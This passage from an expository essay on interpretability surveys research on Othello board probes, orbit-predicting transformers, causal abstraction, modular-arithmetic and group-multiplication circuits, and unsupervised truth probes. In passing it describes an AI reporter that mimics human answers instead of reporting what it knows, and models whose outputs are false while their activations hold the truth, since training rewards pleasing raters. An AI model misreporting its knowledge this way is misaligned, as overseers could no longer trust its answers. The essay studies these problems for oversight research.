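The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' lowest error in any layer was 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer of their own, got the error down to 1.7%, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network. An untrained network also preserves some traces of the moves, so a probe that worked out the board by itself from those traces should have done better there.

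To intervene, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed. In another 1,000 positions that legal play could never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore uses the information the probe reads, even for boards unlike any in its training data. The researchers concluded that it represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

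### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler translation for the same network. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player instead of by its colour. With these labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer. In the same comparison, linear probes for colour never exceeded 75.0%, while nonlinear ones reached 98.7%.

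The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player, and w be 1 if that player is White. The disc is black when exactly one of m and w is 1, so its colour is their exclusive-or (XOR).

| Owner of the disc | Current player | m | w | Black? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current player | Black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
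| Current player | White | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opponent | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent | White | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the activations record m and w along two separate directions. A linear probe computes am + bw + c and outputs "black" if the result is positive. Getting both black rows right requires a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. Getting both white rows right requires c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions, so every linear probe gets at least one row wrong. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product mw, which is 1 only when m and w are both 1. It can then compute m + w − 2mw, which is 1 in the black rows and 0 in the white rows.

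If the network had also stored colour along a direction of its own, a linear probe for colour would have worked. The probe's failure suggests that the network doesn't store colour this way. Doing so would be of little use, because the rules are the same for both players and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since the labels that seem sensible to a person may not be the ones a model uses.

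Their interventions were also simpler. They gave one of the opponent's discs to the current player by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 when they changed nothing.

In any single position, changing a disc's owner also changes its colour, so one successful intervention cannot show whether the vector represents ownership or colour. The evidence for ownership is that the same vector works whichever player is to move. If it represented "black", adding it on White's turns would have had the opposite of the intended effect.

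Li and colleagues had therefore found the right board but described it in the wrong terms. A method that used their labels and accepted only linear probes would have missed the board. Ownership is a familiar idea to Othello players, so the better labels were easy to test once somebody thought of them.

### One board or many local rules

Even though probes can find a board in the network, some of its predictions may not depend on that board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer in which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest in which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through a game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal.

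They suggested that simpler rules might be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. However, changing the board representation changed late predictions as expected, leaving 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. The network may therefore have more than one route to a legal move. This resembles a conceptual Doppelgänger, although the shortcut may not represent the board at all. Because the interventions worked, they would not have revealed the possible shortcut on their own. The researchers noticed it by comparing when the board and the moves became readable.

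Later work is divided. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, attributed the network's success to many separate rules of thumb instead of a coherent world model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. They considered this much stronger evidence for a board model than earlier studies had offered. Their result makes it less likely that the board model is peculiar to one network, but doesn't show how any of these networks computes the board. The two claims may also be compatible, because many local rules, each covering a few squares, could together produce an accurate representation of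 the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a trained network learns a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and examined the network's predictions for other sequences. A network that generalises from the board should predict the same label for any two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels when the boards differ.

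The researchers scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained one scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. The trained network confused different boards more often when they allowed the same legal moves. The researchers also trained a network to output the whole board. Even when it got squares wrong, its board often had the correct set of legal moves. So these networks seem to generalise partly from the list of legal moves, which they were originally trained to predict.

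This is weaker evidence against a board model than it may seem. A probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴) if errors on different squares were independent. Learning random labels is also an unusual task. A network that represents the board can also represent other things, such as the order of the moves, and further training may use those instead.

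Othello training helped a great deal on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one with Othello training reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without it reached 75.4%. They also found that types of network that scored better on the random-label test tended to do better on such tasks. Othello training therefore gives a network usable information about the board, but the network doesn't consistently rely on the board when it learns another task.

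### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to physics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's laws explain why the orbits have that shape, and they also give quantities that Kepler's geometry cannot, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's laws.

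They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits extremely well. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and further trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

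In another experiment, the researchers trained the network further to predict the force between a sun and a planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include the distance.

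For comparison, the researchers made predictions with a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples, so this technique can find the law when the predictions follow it.

This result calls for caution because the training data did not require Newton's law. The researchers produced each orbit by solving Kepler's equation and ignored the planets' pull on one another, so a network could predict the orbits perfectly from the geometry of ellipses. On this data, Kepler's account is a look-alike of Newton's. A network trained on planets that visibly disturb each other might learn something different.

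The comparison was also uneven. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so the network could barely infer that mass from the positions, whereas the comparison method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. When they tested force vectors in our own solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. When they tested the size of the force, they included two true values from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements can in principle reveal both masses. This network did no better, and its predictions followed F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

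The researchers also tried a small version of the force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. For each of five solar systems, the models received the planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The models had surely encountered Newton's law in text, so the experiment shows that they did not apply it to unlabelled numbers, which is different from lacking the concept.

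Similarly, the orbit network's failure to learn forces from a few examples doesn't prove that none of its activations represent distance or velocity. Vafa and colleagues tested learning because many probes may succeed on the same activations without showing which reading the network relies on. But a test of learning can miss information that further training doesn't use.

Researchers also have to specify the world model before they can run this test. The test depends only on which situations count as the same, so a network that used unfamiliar variables could still pass if they carried the same information as Newton's. A network that grouped situations differently would fail, and researchers could not tell from its score how it had grouped them. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that construct the network's own world model automatically.

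### What a free translator can prove

In Othello, the researchers' conclusion depended on how complicated a probe they allowed. A translator of unlimited complexity can produce almost any set of answers. The toy vault network produces a different activation pattern for each of its four plans, so a translator that may use any rule can look the pattern up in a table and return whatever answer the table lists. It can therefore produce all 16 possible sets of yes-or-no answers to a question about the four plans. One of those sets could be the correct answers to "Is there an egg in the vault?", although nothing in the network represents eggs.

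The problem has a more general version in model theory, a branch of logic. There, an interpretation assigns objects and relations to the words of a language, and a sentence is true under that interpretation if those objects stand in those relations. An interpretation can assign eggs to the word "diamond". Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for such statements, is true under some interpretation.

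In ARC's vault example, the human answers correspond to the sentences, and the predictor's internal states correspond to the objects. Training rewards the reporter for any interpretation that makes those answers true, including one that maps "diamond" to the states the predictor uses for something else. A network has only finitely many states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable interpretation exists for every set of answers, but a large network allows so many interpretations that it is easy for the reporter to choose one that fits.

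This difficulty remains even if developers can rule out the human simulator, which ignores what the predictor represents. A reporter with a scrambled dictionary translates the predictor's states, but wrongly. More labelled answers would eliminate some wrong dictionaries, but they wouldn't expose a reporter that learned to predict what a person would answer and then construct an interpretation that makes this answer true. Model theory provides no method for finding the interpretation developers intend.

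Interventions might seem to solve this, because a translation then has to predict what the network does after a change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that they are not enough if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They studied causal abstraction, an approach that counts a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. A common procedure works as follows:

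1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable.
2. A reversible map converts the network's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the variable.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces those coordinates in one run with their values from the other, converts everything back into activations and lets the network finish.
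4. The researcher makes the same replacement in the algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree.

Training adjusts the map so that the outputs agree as often as possible. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the network's task, some map makes the two agree perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has, for each possible output, some setting of its activations that produces it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Roughly speaking, the activations then contain everything about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself and set the activations to values that produce the required output.

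The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments such maps also worked on networks that could not. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues got 100% agreement on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a smaller task of comparing vectors, they got over 80% on a random network.

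In these experiments, training fits the map to the interventions themselves, so the interventions' success is not independent evidence. The Othello results are stronger in this respect because the researchers trained their probes to read the board and only afterwards checked whether interventions based on them changed the moves as expected. The probes also did much worse on untrained networks, while the maps for the sentence task did not.

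### The case for linear maps and what they assume

Requiring a linear map removes much of this freedom, though not in the toy vault, where a linear probe (a weighted sum with a cutoff) can produce 14 of the 16 possible sets of answers. With four yes-or-no inputs instead of two, it can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible sets. A linear probe that succeeds on many varied cases is therefore less likely to have succeeded just because it was flexible.

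Each neuron in a network begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information stored along a direction. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be one reason linear representations arise, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

The experiments on sentences provide some support. Sutter and colleagues tracked a model with 410 million parameters through training, and it began to learn the task around step 3,000. Their most complicated map gave nearly perfect agreement at every stage, including before training. Agreement under a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would expect if the map depends on what the model has learned. The researchers found this suggestive but could not justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may partly learn the task instead of reading it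 from the model.

A restriction to linear maps assumes that the network stores the concept along one direction or a small set of directions. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts stored in other ways, which a linear map could miss. The dilemma in their title is how to choose maps complex enough to find the concept but not so complex that they can fit anything, and the researchers know of no principled way to do this. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the concept has a linear representation.

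Researchers can also check a map by testing it on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, agreement was low. The map had fitted the particular names, not a general rule. This check works only where researchers know the right answer for the new cases, so it would not expose ARC's human simulator.

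Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on the concept people start with. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, while one looking for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula, would call it linear. In Othello, the researchers could try colour and then ownership because both were familiar ideas. If people don't have the right concept, they cannot tell from a failed linear probe whether the network lacks the concept they tested or represents it in terms they have not considered.

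## Rival explanations of small networks that learn group arithmetic

Researchers broadly agree that the Othello network represents the board, but they disagree about how it computes the board. They have had similar disagreements about networks that learn arithmetic, even though mathematicians understand the task completely and researchers can check every possible input. Several teams gave detailed explanations of these networks and supported them with experiments, but the explanations contradicted each other.

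### Adding numbers on a circle

Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), where "mod 12" means subtracting 12 whenever the total reaches 12 or more. The twelve hours form a *group* under this addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, so (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). One element must change nothing (here 0, the same hour as 12), and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, adding ten hours undoes adding two.

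In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

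To find out what the network had learned, the researchers examined its weights and activations. They found that it turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, and place each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Adding 113 to a adds k full turns and leads back to the same point, which is why angles suit modular addition. The network then works in three steps:

1. Its embedding, a table that converts each input into activations, supplies cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.
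2. Its middle layers compute the position of the sum from two trigonometric identities, cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, its output layer computes cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc. Since cos wc and sin wc are constants for a given c, this is just a weighted sum.

The result is the *logit* of c, the score that the network gives this answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With k = 1, though, the answer next to the correct one scores almost as high, at 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

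The researchers first noticed, to their surprise, that activations rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, then revealed the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits (one for each combination of a, b and c). Replacing the actual logits with this sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers had therefore found an algorithm that nobody had built into the network, although all of its mathematics was familiar.

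### Clock or pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock algorithm and showed that similar networks can add in another way. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention mechanism can multiply quantities from the two inputs. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it gave every input equal weight. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but the second averaged the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

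((cos wa + cos wb)/2, (sin wa + sin wb)/2) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The first factor moves that point towards the centre or through it to the other side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza. The network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to get from half the angle to the full angle. This suits its ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, because two of them can produce an absolute value.

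The sum 8 + 6 on an ordinary clock illustrates both methods. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0). The clock algorithm computes a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which gives 60°, or hour 2. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°. With the approximation, the angle is about 63°, and the nearest hour is still 2.

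The two algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the correct answer. The clock algorithm gives each answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c). The pizza algorithm multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows the effect for four pairs that each add up to 2.

| Sum | Difference between the inputs | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
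| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the hours are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3, which add up to 0, is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for both sums. No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network uses several circles with different frequencies, which compensates for this because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. The averaging network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

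Researchers can therefore tell which algorithm a network uses by checking whether its score for the correct answer depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues divided the average spread of that score among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. The ratio is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the averaging network and 0.85 for the standard one.

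They also isolated single circles in the averaging network and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. If the researchers had known only the clock algorithm, they could have taken 75% as rough confirmation and attributed the rest to noise. They would not have noticed the mistake by finding the circles, because both algorithms use circles.

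The researchers found the pizza algorithm, which was new to them, because the familiar explanation did not account for a pattern. This counts against the claim that empirical methods find only what people already recognise. But the algorithm consists of school trigonometry, so it is closer to Benson-Tilsen's endosystemic novelty, a new item that fits beside existing ones, than to the kind that worries him. Zhong and colleagues also left many networks unexplained. Only 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of their deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles, while others used lines or more complicated curves.

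### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one of the simplest groups. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Its operation combines two rearrangements by doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used representation theory to extend the clock algorithm to such groups. A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches the group's operation, meaning ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). They proposed that a network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). If c = ab, this matrix is the identity and its trace is as large as possible. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

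Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which do not break down into smaller ones. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two for S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects. One records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product's matrix in the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

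The researchers did not fully explain how the network's neurons did the multiplication. Most of the neurons belonged to the standard representation, but the matrix of the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in their activity. The matrices of the two inputs accounted for 76.7%, and about 12% fitted none of the three. The researchers thought this remainder might be a side effect of multiplying with ReLU neurons.

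In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and concluded that the network uses a different algorithm. Their explanation relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one. The 24 rearrangements that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup of S₅. Combining each of them with the same fixed rearrangement gives a *coset*, such as the rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1. Almost every neuron received nearly the same input for all members of a coset.

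To see how such neurons can multiply, suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the object in place j to place 1. Together they move the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j, and the products that do this form a coset. In an example from the paper, a neuron adds 2(i − 3) from the first rearrangement to 2(3 − j) from the second. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero only if the product belongs to the coset. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the cases where i is smaller than j. If both neurons output zero, the product moves the object from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together they identify the rearrangement.

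Both teams had described a real property of the neurons, and the two properties are mathematically related. If a function is constant on the cosets of a subgroup, only certain irreducible representations can appear in it. Anyone who analyses coset neurons using representation theory will therefore find the representations concentrated, much as Chughtai and colleagues did. Conversely, one can often work out an element's coset from its representation matrices. Well-understood mathematics appeared to confirm each account, but neither team had shown exactly how the neurons combine to give the answer.

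### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked for a stricter test. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. The test works as follows:

1. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network from the real one's parameters.
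2. It calculates the smallest lead that the correct answer can have over the others in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

If the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, for example, and the difference between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must be right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 12, the program cannot guarantee anything for that input. The guarantee holds even when the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation only makes the idealised network less similar to the real one.

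The test needed an explanation of how the neurons work together, so the researchers developed one. They noticed that the representation matrices shuffle a finite set of vectors. These vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron for the rearrangements of four objects, and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions for S₅. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair. In the idealised network, the score for an answer z to inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If the idealised network gets one pair of inputs right, it therefore gets all 14,400 right, so the program needs to run it only once.

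The researchers tested this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Running each network on every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. A program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The researchers also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix multiplication account, which had left the key step unexplained.

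A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. But the successful guarantees are stronger evidence than the interventions by Stander and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm as described, the results still seemed to support that algorithm.

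The new account also reconciles the old ones, because a neuron's response to one input has the new structure exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation. It explains why networks in the earlier work learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs 10 vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

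The failed guarantees were also useful. When the researchers inspected the affected networks, they found that many lacked neurons for some pairs, or that a quantity that should have been the same for all pairs varied. They had noticed that something was missing before they knew what it was, which is what a search for unfamiliar concepts requires. However, the test covers only the network's answers, so it could miss a second representation that did not affect them.

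The post *How a network learns a finite group* extends the dispute to other groups but leaves it open. The researcher trained networks on two groups of 104 elements whose representations have the same traces but different matrices. A probe could often identify the coset of the answer perfectly, but it did no better than a control that used only the representations the network relied on, which suggests that cosets were not a separate part of the mechanism. However, the researcher tested only *normal* subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, while most of the circuits that Stander and colleagues described depend on other subgroups. The researcher also predicted which of the two groups would show more use of the full matrices and found the opposite.

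### One network, many correct explanations

Sometimes two explanations differ only in how much detail they include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, you can identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 3.

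59 is prime, so it has no such divisors, but a network can approximate them. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, a group of neurons has frequency 15, so its activity repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. If one of these neurons responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four higher and four lower, almost as if its response depended on the remainder after division by 4. Together, several groups with different periods can single out the answer. The researchers found the same pattern in a clock network.

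At this level, clock and pizza are the same algorithm. The more detailed account is still needed to predict that one circle of a pizza network will confuse 10 + 4 with 9 + 3. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a different kind of network, a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images.

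Researchers struggled to explain modular multiplication because they looked for waves with the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier analyses found that the network needed every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to a Fourier transform designed for addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by writing them as 3² and 3³ and adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, they find that the network uses only a few frequencies and is another clock. As with colour and ownership in Othello, a simple structure looked complicated until researchers described it in the right terms.

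In other cases, several explanations are equally detailed and pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Besides the rival algorithms for XOR, they found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour alone. One part could also have several interpretations, and one algorithm could match several sets of activations.

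One part of a network can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts it as "on" above 0.5, it computes "A or B", but if the cutoff is 1.5, it computes "A and B". Each description is correct for its cutoff, and the rest of the explanation can compensate for the choice. The researchers cite a proposal to require explanations to meet several complementary criteria, which could rule out some candidates but might not leave only one.

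### Unexplained networks with a thousand parameters

These disputes became easier to resolve once someone found a quantity for which the rival explanations gave different values. Researchers could then measure it on every possible input, because even S₅ has only 14,400 pairs of elements. They could also train a hundred networks to see how often an explanation held. Training many networks matters because Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with identical training data and architecture could learn different representations, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another. Because the correct answers were known, it was also clear what a guarantee of accuracy should establish.

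Large language models offer few of these advantages. They have too many possible inputs to check them all, many of their tasks have no formula for the right answer, and training a hundred copies would be extremely expensive. Researchers can still look for patterns that an explanation doesn't account for, which is how they found the pizza algorithm. But they usually explain only one behaviour of a language model at a time, so they expect to leave much unexplained, and an unfamiliar mechanism would be hard to distinguish from everything else the model does.

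Small size alone does not make a network easy to understand. In early 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to a summary in 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters, but its regular structure makes it easier to describe. ARC's standard for full understanding is also stricter. Even after the work on modular addition and other groups, the field is not close to fully understanding the networks in the collection, according to *AlgZoo*.

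Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes an intermediate goal for networks of this size, some of which have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Researchers who understand a network should be able to estimate its average loss without running it on sample inputs, at least as accurately as the usual sampling method does with the same amount of computation. Unlike the guarantees for S₅, the estimate does not have to be a proven bound.

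This goal does not require anyone to recognise the network's concepts. A calculation could succeed by using an unnamed structure, so it could in principle show that researchers had captured something new. Benson-Tilsen could still object, as he does about the simulated calculator, that making a good estimate is not the same as understanding.

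## Truth probes that find something resembling truth

People cannot check all of a language model's answers, as they can for a network trained to add modulo 113. A model's output may be false even when its activations contain the right answer, because training rewards text that resembles human writing or pleases human raters. Researchers have therefore tried to read truth from the activations. A probe that did this reliably would be a small version of ARC's direct translator, but a probe might instead read a look-alike of truth.

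### A search that uses no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels for which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", completed each one twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations on both texts. To remove the obvious difference in the final word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gave each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

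Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

- consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless at least one number is close to 0. For the question about 22 + 59, where the right answer is "No", four possible probes would score as follows.

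| Probe's response | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (right) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gets every answer right has the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong, so at best the method sorts texts into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy, though they described a way to choose without labelled data in principle.

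The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and completing stories. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models resisted the misleading prompts, so the evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one came mainly from UnifiedQA.

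### Other features that flip

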